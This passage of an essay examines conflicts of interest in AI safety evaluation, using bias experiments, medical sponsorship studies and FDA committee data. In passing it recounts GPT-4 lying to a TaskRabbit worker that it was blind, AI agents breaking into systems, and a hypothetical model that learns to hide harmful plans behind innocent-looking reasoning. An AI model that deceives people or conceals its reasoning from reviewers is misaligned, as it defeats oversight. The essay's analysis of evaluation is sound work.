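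Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think insularity has already damaged research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its makers did not intend. Most of the papers reporting it come from a small, overlapping group of authors, who belong to a close community that expects superhuman AI soon. In one much-quoted story, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and falsely told him it was blind. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the danger seriously. Since they wrote, AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems outside any experiment, so the case for concern no longer depends only on staged scenarios.

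AI safety researchers collaborate mostly with each other, and so do researchers in AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as biased algorithms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Roytburg and Miller, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety researchers did 73.5% of their joint work with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers did 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers. The figures leave out forum posts and unreviewed papers, so they miss the part of AI safety that critics consider most closed. But about half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields, so the division may be less sharp than the percentages suggest.

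Funding may also be broader than critics think. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as national institutes in Britain, Canada and elsewhere began funding research.

### Who gains if the danger is large, and who if it is small

People known for warning about AI get more invitations, donations and followers when the danger seems large. A professor who has spent years calling the danger science fiction would be embarrassed if it turned out to be real, and an engineer who has devoted a career to AI may not want to think of it as harmful. These incentives can change quickly. An academic who worried about human extinction once risked looking foolish. Now the subject is a "super, super hot topic" for students, according to Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard. Applications to the training programme MATS rose about twentyfold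 in three years.

Philosophers debated these incentives in July 2026. O'Connor and Callender (2026), in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, asked journals to make authors disclose their ties to industry. They feared that AI companies might copy the tobacco industry, which influenced research partly by funding work on the questions it wanted studied. Victor Kumar (2026), in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, supported disclosure but thought the larger bias was against AI. He argued that philosophers whose careers depend on finding problems with AI also have a conflict of interest, and that chatbots make academics' teaching harder and threaten their status. Kumar says he has taken no money from AI companies, and he disclosed a grant from a research consortium and the John Templeton Foundation.

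Kumar drew on *The Negativity Crisis of AI Ethics* (2025), in which Königs attributes the gloom to three features of the discipline. First, AI ethicists are expected to comment on new technology, while most philosophers work on old puzzles. Second, an unwritten rule discourages purely favourable comment. Reviewers would find it odd, for example, if a paper argued that ChatGPT is good for educational justice because it is cheap. Third, academics have to keep publishing and winning grants, so they look for something to worry about. Königs admits that the unwritten rule is partly conjecture. He also sees a sensible reason for it, since a problem calls for action and good news usually does not. This makes the imbalance easier to defend, but it does not help a reader who wants to know whether AI does more good than harm.

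Callender replied to Kumar that a few biased papers can do great damage even when most of the literature is sound, as a handful of scientists did by casting doubt on climate change. He and Kumar may both be right, because critics of AI could dominate the journals while lawmakers hear mostly from the few authors with industry money.

People can also be critical of AI without expecting a catastrophe. An expert on biased hiring software gains attention if AI's present harms seem serious, but may lose it if public concern shifts to extinction. Roytburg and Miller report a common complaint in AI ethics that the focus on extinction takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Such an expert can therefore have a stake both in finding that AI is harmful now and in playing down the risk of extinction.

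### Whether belief and ambition are conflicts of interest

Bero and Grundy, health researchers at the University of Sydney, think it is a mistake to call career, reputation, belief and loyalty conflicts of interest. Every scientist has a training, opinions and ambitions. If each of these counts, conflicts seem unavoidable, and institutions lose the will to deal with the financial ones, for which the evidence of harm is strongest. They cite a Scottish judge who ruled against a smoker's claim in 2005. He considered the tobacco company's well-paid experts less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, because the unpaid experts had devoted their careers to the subject.

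They also fear that officials will use the broader definition to exclude critics. Lenzer (2016), in *When is a point of view a conflict of interest?*, investigated how the US Food and Drug Administration chose its advisers. The agency had rejected experts who had raised safety concerns about drugs and devices, but could not name one it had excluded for being too enthusiastic.

Others think belief and ambition can bias people as strongly as money. *Understanding "interests"*, an article on conflicts in medicine, accepts that non-financial interests have been studied less than financial ones, but cites growing evidence that they cause problems. It lists beliefs, career advancement, status and the wish to get along with others as examples. The journal *Science*, for example, already asks authors to declare political, religious or ideological beliefs that might interfere with unbiased publication.

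Bero and Grundy offer three rules of thumb for recognising a true conflict of interest: the person could in theory get rid of it, it biases them in a consistent direction, and its influence can spread well beyond them. They accept that a personal relationship can qualify, even though its effects rarely spread far.

In an invented example, a researcher has predicted for twenty years that advanced AI will probably cause a catastrophe. She has written a book about it and runs an institute that donors support because of that prediction. A company asks her to review its claim that a new model is safe. The table applies the three rules to her book and her job, and adds two more familiar ties for comparison.

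| Stake | Could she get rid of it? | Which way does it pull? | How far does it spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the company | Yes, by selling them | Usually towards the company | Widely, if many reviewers own them |
| A friend on the company's safety team | In theory, or someone else could review the friend's work | Towards the friend | Rarely beyond this review |
| Twenty years of public predictions | No | Towards finding danger | To her readers |
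| Her job at the institute | Yes, by resigning | Towards finding danger | To her staff and the research they do |

Her job passes all three tests. Her predictions fail the first, and Bero and Grundy would probably say they fail the second too, because a scientist can win fame on either side of a question. That is true of a student still choosing a side, but she has spent twenty years on one, and outsiders can guess fairly well which answer would please her. The first test is also an odd way to judge danger, since a stake she cannot give up may influence her for longer than one she can sell. It is more useful for choosing remedies, because telling her to give up her past would be pointless.

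The Institute of Medicine's definition is clearer. Under it, she has a conflict because her reputation and job depend on the danger being real. Her belief alone would not be a conflict, since she could change a private opinion without losing anything.

The critics of Bero and Grundy are right that interests other than money can create a conflict, but excluding people is often a poor remedy. A company that rejected this researcher for her record would also have to reject a professor who has spent twenty years calling the danger a fantasy, and it might be left with reviewers who had hardly thought about the question. Bero and Grundy would have experts explain how their background might affect their judgment, and would deliberately include people with opposing views. The company could also ask the researcher to write down, before she sees the evidence, what results would convince her that the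 model is safe. If she can't name any, the company has a good reason to look for someone else.

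## How much a stake changes what researchers find

It is hard to compare researchers who have a stake with researchers who don't, because people choose their employers. Someone who joins an AI company may already have thought its models were safe. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing who gets a stake, so a consistent difference between the groups must come from the stake.

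### A lawsuit and an audit

In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues ran experiments on a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist demanded $100,000 from a car driver after an accident. Participants worked in pairs, one playing the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case. Each then guessed how much a judge who had read the same material awarded, and earned a small reward for coming close. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and each participant lost $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without a deal.

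The judge had awarded $30,560. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that participants playing the motorcyclist guessed an award almost twice as large, on average, as those playing the driver did. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were much more likely to end up in a costly dispute.

In *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, Autor (2006) describes a 1995 version of the bargaining experiment in which some participants learned their side before reading the testimony, and others only after reading it and guessing the award. Those who knew their side from the start settled less often. Everyone knew their side by the time they bargained, so the difference suggests that knowing it earlier affected how participants read the evidence. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and found a much smaller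 effect, and one of their statistical analyses favoured no effect. They call the replication a success because the effect was in the same direction, but the size of the original effect now looks unreliable.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested 139 auditors from one of the four biggest accounting firms. Each read five invented cases in which a company's accounts stretched the rules. Half were told that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those told they worked for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told they worked for the investor.

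That difference was barely statistically significant, and a difference in the auditors' own valuations was not significant. But the stake was only a line in the instructions, with no real client to please, and the auditors had reasons to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which closed after being convicted of obstructing justice, and they had signed a consent form entitled "Auditor independence and bias".

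For their second experiment, Moore and his co-authors recruited 112 people in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. The advisers reported to their clients on the value of a company, then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. Eight professors had valued the company at $14 million, and advisers earned an extra $3 if this second valuation came within $3 million of that. The sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. When the experimenters asked how much their role had shifted their valuations, the sellers' advisers estimated $0.9 million upwards and the buyers' advisers $0.1 million downwards. These estimates account for about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap between the two groups' valuations.

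How the advisers were paid made no detectable difference to these private valuations. Some had a fixed fee, some earned more if the price suited their client, and some hoped for more business from the client. In a third experiment every adviser had a fixed fee, and the two sides still disagreed by about $5 million. Working for one side was enough to bias people, so a flat fee does not make an evaluator neutral.

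Money may still matter. The second experiment had only 56 advisers, divided among three pay schemes and two sides, and they could gain only a few dollars, so it is weak evidence about an employee with a million dollars in shares. In a field experiment in India with real fees, auditors reported more truthfully under a scheme in which the firms they inspected no longer chose and paid them.

### Why sincere people are affected

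The advisers probably believed their private valuations, because they could earn more by being accurate. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this kind of process "moral seduction" and argues that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to people evaluating information selectively. People give more weight to the facts that help their side and later recall those facts more easily. In Hippel and Hoeppner's replication, knowing one's side affected the chance of a settlement entirely through this skewed weighing of the arguments.

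People can become biased towards a side simply by being assigned to it. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned 391 law students to argue one side of an insider-trading case in class or to act as judges, then asked them in an anonymous survey who would win in the Supreme Court. More than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued against it. The judges fell in between. Most of the students had learned their role no more than about 40 minutes before the survey, and they gained nothing by favouring their side.

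In two of the semesters, Spamann reminded half the students that they should now answer as "a neutral, sober observer", with no detectable effect. This was one case in one course, but the students' position resembles that of a safety engineer who has spent months writing her company's argument that a model is safe. If her manager then asks for her honest opinion, she may answer sincerely and still be biased.

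Asking people to list the weaknesses of their own side worked much better than reminding them about bias. Babcock and colleagues gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students and asked about half the pairs to make such a list before bargaining. The average gap between the two sides' guesses was $4,676 in these pairs and $21,783 in the others. Of the pairs who made the list, 96% settled, compared with 65% of the rest. In an earlier experiment, the researchers had only told people about the bias, which did not help. Those people expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

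The experiment had only 49 pairs, and the instructions may have hinted at what the researchers hoped to see. But other researchers have reduced several kinds of bias by asking people to argue against their own positions. An AI evaluator could do the same with little effort by writing down the best reasons to reject her conclusion before signing the report.

### Company-sponsored medical studies

Medicine has the most evidence on whether such biases reach published research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* is a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other sponsors. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials behind those papers at more than 8,000.

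The review reports its results as risk ratios. A ratio of 1 means a feature was equally common in both groups, and a ratio above 1 means it was more common in industry-sponsored studies.

| What the reviewers compared | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on whether the product works favour it | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
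| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 out of 100 independently sponsored studies found that a drug worked, about 76 out of 100 industry-sponsored studies would too. The figure for harms is too uncertain to show a difference.

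Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called it "definitive evidence" of bias, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). That is too strong, because the review rates the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The review also pools some studies that its own authors wrote, which is a mild case of reviewing one's own work. And companies may get better results partly because they drop weak drugs before paying for a large trial. But a good drug needs no exaggeration, so this would not explain why conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies.

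Standard measures of study quality did not explain the difference. The reviewers found no difference between the two groups in how often researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, hid the next assignment from the staff enrolling patients, kept track of people who dropped out or reported all their outcomes. Industry-sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment.

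These checks detect careless or dishonest work within a study, but not a comparison that favours the product from the start. For example, a company can run a flawless trial that compares its new painkiller with too low a dose of an old one. The checks also miss trials that were never published. *Negative pressure wound therapy*, an assessment of a treatment that applies suction to wounds, lists badly chosen comparisons and restrictions on publication among the problems that researchers associate with industry sponsorship. One manufacturer had sponsored about two thirds of the randomised trials of the treatment, but there was too little data to tell whether this had affected the results.

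The pattern varies across branches of medicine. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counts eleven studies of the question in surgery. Five found a link between sponsorship and positive results, and six did not. Only two of the eleven had searched for trials systematically.

The degree of company involvement may matter too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Trials that published their full protocol were no less likely to favour the sponsor, so publishing a detailed plan may do little to remove this kind of bias.

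### Four routes of influence

A stake can affect which questions researchers ask, how they design a study, how they read the results and what they publish. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, give examples of all four from technology companies, mainly Meta. They are critics who chose the examples to support their argument, so the examples show how influence can work but not how common it is.

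A company can influence which questions get asked without telling anyone what to find. It can fund honest researchers whose views already suit it and leave them alone. Their careers then advance faster than their colleagues', and in time they edit journals and review other people's papers. A company can also pay for sound research on a different cause of the same problem, as Coca-Cola did with studies of inactivity and obesity. Google, Facebook and Twitter all supported research on "nudges" that discourage users from sharing false information. That work may be useful, but it draws attention to users' behaviour and away from the platforms' design. An AI company could similarly fund many studies on how criminals misuse models and few on whether it releases models too early.

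*How a study is designed.* Twitter, now X, tested whether fact-checking notes written by users reduced the spread of misleading posts. The notes looked effective, but the researchers measured sharing only after a note had appeared, when most of it had already happened. Measuring all the sharing would have led to a very different conclusion. Khan, Sauve and colleagues (2026) complain in *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* that developers report a model's accuracy, which is easy to calculate, although patients need to know whether the model improves their health. An AI company that wants a reassuring result could test a model without the search tools and extra computing time that a determined attacker would give it.

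*How results are read.* Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Meta's researchers used a looser limit of 10% in a study of benefits to well-being. Meta's joint project with academics on the 2020 US election was stricter, because it tested many possible effects and corrected for the greater chance of a false alarm. It found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had stopped using the platform. The probability of getting a result at least that large by chance was 1.5% before the correction and 7.6% after it, so the researchers did not count the effect as significant. Such corrections are good practice, but the danger is that companies will apply strict standards to harms and loose ones to benefits.

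*What gets published.* Four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children, including children using its virtual-reality headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. Selective publication can mislead even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose a company tests twenty safeguards that do nothing, each with a 5% chance of looking effective by luck. On average, one will look effective, and if the company publishes only that test, readers will see only a success.

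Independent researchers cannot easily correct these distortions if the company also controls the data. Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for the data. They published several papers before anyone discovered that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that this was intentional, but it shows that outside researchers can get wrong answers when they depend on a company for data.

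### How many ties stay hidden

Meta's research website lists more than a thousand people who received its grants or fellowships. Bak-Coleman and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic papers, and found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged funding from Facebook or Meta. They treat this as evidence that researchers regularly fail to disclose such ties.

One number is a count of people and the other is a count of papers, and some recipients may have published nothing with the money while others published several papers. The catalogue may also miss some acknowledgements. The comparison therefore suggests that many ties stay hidden, but it cannot show what share. Some papers also named an industry funder and then declared no competing interests. The study attributes this to the habits of the field and a belief that the money makes no difference, which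 fits the experiments on how badly people judge their own bias.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* measured the share of AI safety testing that companies control, but not whether companies reach different results from outsiders. No study described here does. The medical risk ratios cannot be applied directly to AI, because drug trials are similar enough to pool and most have declared funding. AI evaluations vary much more, and a "favourable" result is harder to define when some researchers gain from alarming findings and others from reassuring ones.

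### How to measure bias in AI safety research

A study like Cochrane's would start with a question that many groups have asked about the same models, such as whether a model helps beginners with a dangerous task in biology. The researchers would check public records as well as the paper itself for each author's shares, employers and grants. People who did not know who wrote each paper would then rate how dangerous the model looked based on the results and, separately, on the conclusions. The researchers would analyze authors with ties to AI companies separately from authors whose donors fear a catastrophe.

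Suppose that 60% of papers by authors without company ties find little danger, and that such ties multiply this share by 1.27, Cochrane's ratio. A study would need about 130 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There may not be that many comparable papers, and the study would need more if the same few people had written most of them. Company staff may also get different results because they have better access to the model, so it would be fairest to compare groups with similar access.

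An experiment could separate a stake's effect on judgment from the effect of unequal access to evidence. The organisers would take real arguments that a model is safe, remove the names and add errors to some of them. They would tell each reviewer, at random, that they were working for the developer, a government agency or a foundation worried about catastrophe. All the reviewers would receive the same evidence, the same fee and a bonus for accuracy. The organisers could then measure bias in each direction by checking whether reviewers working for the developer missed more of the errors and whether those working for the foundation reported more faults that did not exist. They could also ask half of the reviewers to argue against their own conclusions first, to test the remedy from the motorcycle case. Years of friendships and vesting shares might have a larger effect than an afternoon of working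 for an assigned client.

Neither design would detect research that nobody published. Detecting it would require companies and outside evaluators to register each evaluation before starting, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, so that others could count the ones that were never published. A company could still run a test privately and register it only if the result was favorable, but an embedded evaluator who could see the company's computing logs would have a good chance of noticing this.

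## Whether scrutiny needs people with no stake, and whether they know enough

If a stake can bias honest researchers without their noticing, an obvious remedy is to have people with no stake check their conclusions. Critics doubt that such people exist, and doubt even more that they know enough about frontier AI to be useful.

### The argument for disinterested scrutiny

The argument has four premises:

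1. The evidence about the dangers of advanced AI is ambiguous.
2. Companies keep much of it secret.
3. People tend to read ambiguous evidence in the way that suits their interests.
4. The public bears most of the cost if the judgment is wrong.

If all four are true, people with no stake in the answer should do at least some of the judging. Company researchers may still be right, and they should still test their own models.

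Disagreement among researchers supports the first premise. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a survey in which roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI above 10%, while the rest put it lower or gave no figure. But some questions are more open than others. A test can show whether a model is able to break into a particular computer network, but it is much harder to find out whether the model would try to do so in an untested situation.

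Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, supports the second premise in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), where he warns that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy, since a full description of how to get around a model's safeguards would help criminals. But if companies published everything, readers with different interests could argue about the evidence. Because companies don't, everyone else has to rely on the few people who can see it. The second premise also limits the conclusion, because an outsider with no stake and no access can't do much.

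The experiments on lawsuits and audits support the third premise, although interests in AI can pull people towards alarm as well as towards reassurance.

The fourth premise needs a qualification. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill AI company employees too, so they have a strong reason to judge that risk correctly. Smaller disasters would mostly harm other people. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could earn an extra $10 billion from a release that has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage and bankrupting the company. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is only $5 billion, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. The release is therefore a good bet for shareholders but a bad one for society, unless its users gain more than $10 billion from it.

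### Judging a claim by its source

It is a fallacy to discount a claim because of who makes it if the claim comes with evidence that anyone can check. If an Anthropic employee who owns shares in the company publishes a test together with all of the model's answers, her shares are a reason to look closely at the result but not to reject it. Many claims about AI safety, however, are closer to testimony. If she says she has read thousands of internal transcripts and found nothing alarming, readers have only her word for it, so they have to ask how likely she would be to say this even if it were false.

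In an invented example, half of all new models are safe. A reviewer with no stake calls 90% of the safe models safe, and 20% of the unsafe ones. A reviewer who owns shares in the developer is more lenient, and calls 95% of the safe models safe, and 50% of the unsafe ones.

| Reviewer | If she says "safe", the chance that the model is safe | If she says "unsafe", the chance that the model is unsafe |
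|---|---|---|
| No stake | 82% | 89% |
| Owns shares | 66% | 91% |

The shareholder's reassurance is weaker evidence than the other reviewer's, but it still raises the chance that the model is safe from 50% to 66%, so ignoring her would be a mistake. Her warning is slightly stronger evidence than the other reviewer's, because it takes more to make her raise the alarm. In real cases nobody knows exactly how lenient a shareholder is, so readers can only guess how much to discount a shareholder's reassurance.

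### Warnings from people with shares

In September 2026 several Anthropic researchers gave warnings that seemed to go against their interests. Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that two colleagues still at the company publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science work there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising very capable models, wrote that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones.

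These warnings are evidence against the view that people with a stake in AI always play down its dangers. Critics explain them differently, saying that AI companies exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would suit the largest firms. That explanation does not fit Coxon well. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, and that he said he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still has equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so damage to Anthropic might help him. But Fortune (2026) reports that he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

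A financial motive is harder to rule out for people who still work at the company. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, replies that Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in language models. This is a good answer to the charge of hype, but it also means that Hubinger was worried before he saw any of today's secret models. People who fear AI often join safety teams because of that fear, so a large number of worried employees is weaker evidence than it seems about what they have seen inside. The senior staff Marks mentions may worry more because they know more, or because the company's earliest recruits were the most worried to begin with.

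Warning about AI in general is also different from criticising one's own employer. Hubinger added that he believes Anthropic is trying its best. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise on safety, although he feared that competition would push it to cut corners. He described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first", because they think no rival would be as responsible. For people who reason this way, the danger of AI is a reason for their company to build it. A general warning therefore threatens their interests much less than the shareholder's "unsafe" in the table would threaten hers, because she would be judging a particular model that her company wanted to sell.

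### Whether anyone has no stake

Transformative AI would affect everyone's work, savings and safety, so strictly speaking nobody is disinterested. But a stake can bias someone's judgment only if one answer would serve that stake better than another. A reviewer who wants her children to survive has a strong interest in AI safety, and getting the answer right serves that interest best.

The size of the stake matters too. Suppose a professor has $200,000 in a pension fund that keeps 3% of its money in the developer's shares. If her report lowers the share price by 6%, she loses $360. A safety employee with $1.6 million in shares would lose $96,000 from the same fall. A rule that treated both as conflicted would exclude almost everyone with a pension.

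Choosing laypeople does not guarantee independence either. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) appoints patients and consumers to the committees that advise it on new drugs. These representatives rarely have direct financial ties to drug companies, but many may belong to groups that do. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* cites an estimate that 68% of patient advocacy organisations receive donations from makers of drugs, medical devices and biotechnology. For 12% of the organisations, the industry supplies more than half the funding.

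A panel on AI could easily have the same problem. A consumer group might take money from a technology company, and an illustrators' union would have reason to want bad news about AI because its members fear for their jobs. Advocates of disinterested scrutiny should therefore ask for reviewers whose stakes are small compared with those of the developer's staff, and for panels whose members do not all stand to gain from the same answer.

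### The expertise objection

A reviewer with no stake may not understand what she is reviewing. Very few people have trained a frontier model or tried to control one, and nearly all of them learned to do it at an AI company. The companies publish only part of what they know, and their methods can change within months, so even a well-read reviewer who relies on published papers may know little about this year's models.

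For example, a company may argue that its model is safe because the model writes out its reasoning before acting and none of that reasoning contains a harmful plan. An outsider might accept this because such reasoning was informative in earlier models. An engineer at the company might know that the latest round of training rewarded the model for reasoning that looked harmless, which could have taught it to hide its plans. The outsider would then give the wrong answer despite having no reason to deceive anyone.

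A reviewer with no stake can be less reliable than a biased one who knows more. Suppose we add a third reviewer to the two in the invented example. She has no stake but misses most of the faults, so she calls 90% of the safe models and 70% of the unsafe ones "safe". When she calls a model safe, the chance that it is safe is only 56%, compared with 66% when the biased but competent shareholder does.

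Knowing how to build AI may not be enough either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many skilled AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew the least worried the least. The author attributes the lower concern to the lack of knowledge. But people who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers, and a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

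METR, which reviews companies' safety claims from outside, largely accepts the objection that outsiders may not know enough. In an appeal for donations, it said the companies' arguments are growing more complex and depend on fine details of how they train their models and build their safeguards. It therefore wants to hire researchers who might otherwise work at the companies, and has to compete with the "skyrocketing" pay there. It said growing its team was the central constraint on publishing more and better research. The companies do pay more, though METR had a reason to stress what it lacks because it was asking for money.

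Some researchers do move into independent safety research. Benton announced in September 2026 that he would soon join METR. The same month, International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that Josh Engels of Google DeepMind was making a similar move. A recruit like Benton brings recent knowledge that METR could hardly get from published papers.

But although he is well informed, he is not disinterested. He has friends and a former manager at Anthropic, and he has publicly said that the AI companies are "endangering all our lives", so he might be embarrassed to find that one of them had its risks under control. His inside knowledge will also go out of date unless companies keep showing METR how their methods change. METR admits to some conflicting incentives of its own. At the time of its appeal, it had never accepted payment from frontier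 companies for evaluations, but it used their models for free. It also accepted donations from their employees, except senior decision-makers, and limited these donations to half of its funding.

Outsiders have some advantages that more training inside a company would not provide. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that they may find it easier to disagree with the companies, and that they work on methods the companies neglect, some of which the companies later adopt. The fund supports such researchers, so it has an interest in this argument. But the point about neglected methods is plausible, because a university group without a giant model has to study other things.

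The expertise objection is also stronger for some tasks than others. A reviewer needs detailed knowledge of how a model was trained to judge whether it could be hiding its plans. She needs much less to notice that a company tested one version of the model and released another, or dropped the results of six test runs. A statistician or a security auditor from outside AI could catch both.

### Votes on drug advisory committees

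The FDA has had to choose between expertise and independence for decades. Its advisory committees discuss the evidence on a drug and vote, and the agency then decides. Drug companies often want to hire the same specialists as consultants that the FDA wants on its committees. A member with a disqualifying financial interest can take part only with a waiver. By 2009 the agency gave waivers only to people with essential expertise and conflicting interests of $50,000 or less.

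*Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007) scored 124 committee members at 16 meetings on an index of expertise that combined their publications, citations and years of experience. Members with conflict-of-interest waivers averaged 0.40, and those without averaged 0.31. The amount of money at stake, typically about $14,500, was almost unrelated to expertise.

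Ackerley and her co-authors then looked for people to replace 17 of the members with waivers. They found 70 candidates at least as expert as the average member with a waiver, but judged that many of them would need waivers too. They concluded that nobody could be sure of filling a committee with unconflicted experts, and that trying would cost much more and might delay decisions. Several public interest groups read the same data differently and told the FDA that it could easily find qualified people without conflicts, according to Drug Store News' *Interest groups dispute study on FDA conflict-of-interest waivers* (2007). The researchers never contacted the candidates, so nobody knew how many would have agreed to serve.

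The FDA might also have eased the shortage by recruiting more widely. *FDA Advisory Committees*, a review by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that FDA officials considered word of mouth the best way to recruit members, although it produced a limited number of names. AI evaluators who hire mainly from their own circle may be making the same mistake.

Removing a conflicted expert without replacing them can leave a committee dangerously short of expertise. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, describes a committee meeting about whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar harmed the heart. No cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest.

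Researchers have disagreed about whether committee members with conflicts of interest vote differently. Peter Lurie of Public Citizen and his colleagues studied meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found a weak link between some kinds of financial ties and votes for a drug. Excluding the conflicted members' votes would not have changed the outcome at any of the 76 meetings about particular products.

The FDA objected that Lurie had treated a tie to any drug company as a reason to vote yes, when someone who consults for a competitor would more naturally want the drug to fail. Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009), in *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, extended the data to early 2008 and found no evidence that members favoured their own financial interests. The FDA commissioned this work while critics were attacking its waivers, so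 it had a stake in the answer.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) used more data (1,379 members and 15,739 votes over 15 years) and separated ties to the drug's sponsor from ties to its competitors. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference from members without ties. To make them easier to read, the last column assumes that 60% of members without ties vote for the sponsor.

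| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Probability of a result this large by chance | Share voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | 60% (assumed) |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 48% | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 3% | 69% |
| Advisory board of the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.5% | 88% |

The table suggests that earlier studies found so little because they often combined ties that have opposite effects. The figure for advisory boards is striking, but it doesn't prove that a seat on a board changes anyone's vote, since a company may invite specialists who already like its drugs.

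Congress later passed a law that effectively excluded committee members with conflicts of interest. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) found that members' average expertise then fell sharply and that they became more likely to vote for approval. People who blamed conflicts for lenient votes would have expected fewer votes for approval. Perhaps the new members knew less about what can go wrong with a drug. The extra votes may also have been correct, since we can't tell from vote counts which drugs deserved approval.

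One reason for the small effects may be that members had little to gain. In *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*, Golec and Vernon (2009) examined how share prices moved around 24 committee meetings in 2006 and found mostly weak or statistically insignificant effects. The FDA partly funded the research, and the part about particular drugs covered only 12 companies. A review of a frontier AI model might move a share price more, because investors often know a lot about a drug before the committee meets but very little about an unreleased model.

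The economist Danielle Li measured the trade-off between expertise and bias more directly in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), using grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. She found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. Overall, expertise improved decisions at least as much as bias harmed them, so requiring impartial reviewers might have led to worse choices.

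These studies are good evidence against automatically excluding every expert with a conflict of interest, but they don't show that conflicts in AI are harmless. A drug committee has several members who can outvote a biased colleague, and they all receive the same briefing. Often only one organisation evaluates an AI model, and it may depend on the developer for its data. Any bias in that organisation would directly affect the result.

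### A tournament between generalists and specialists

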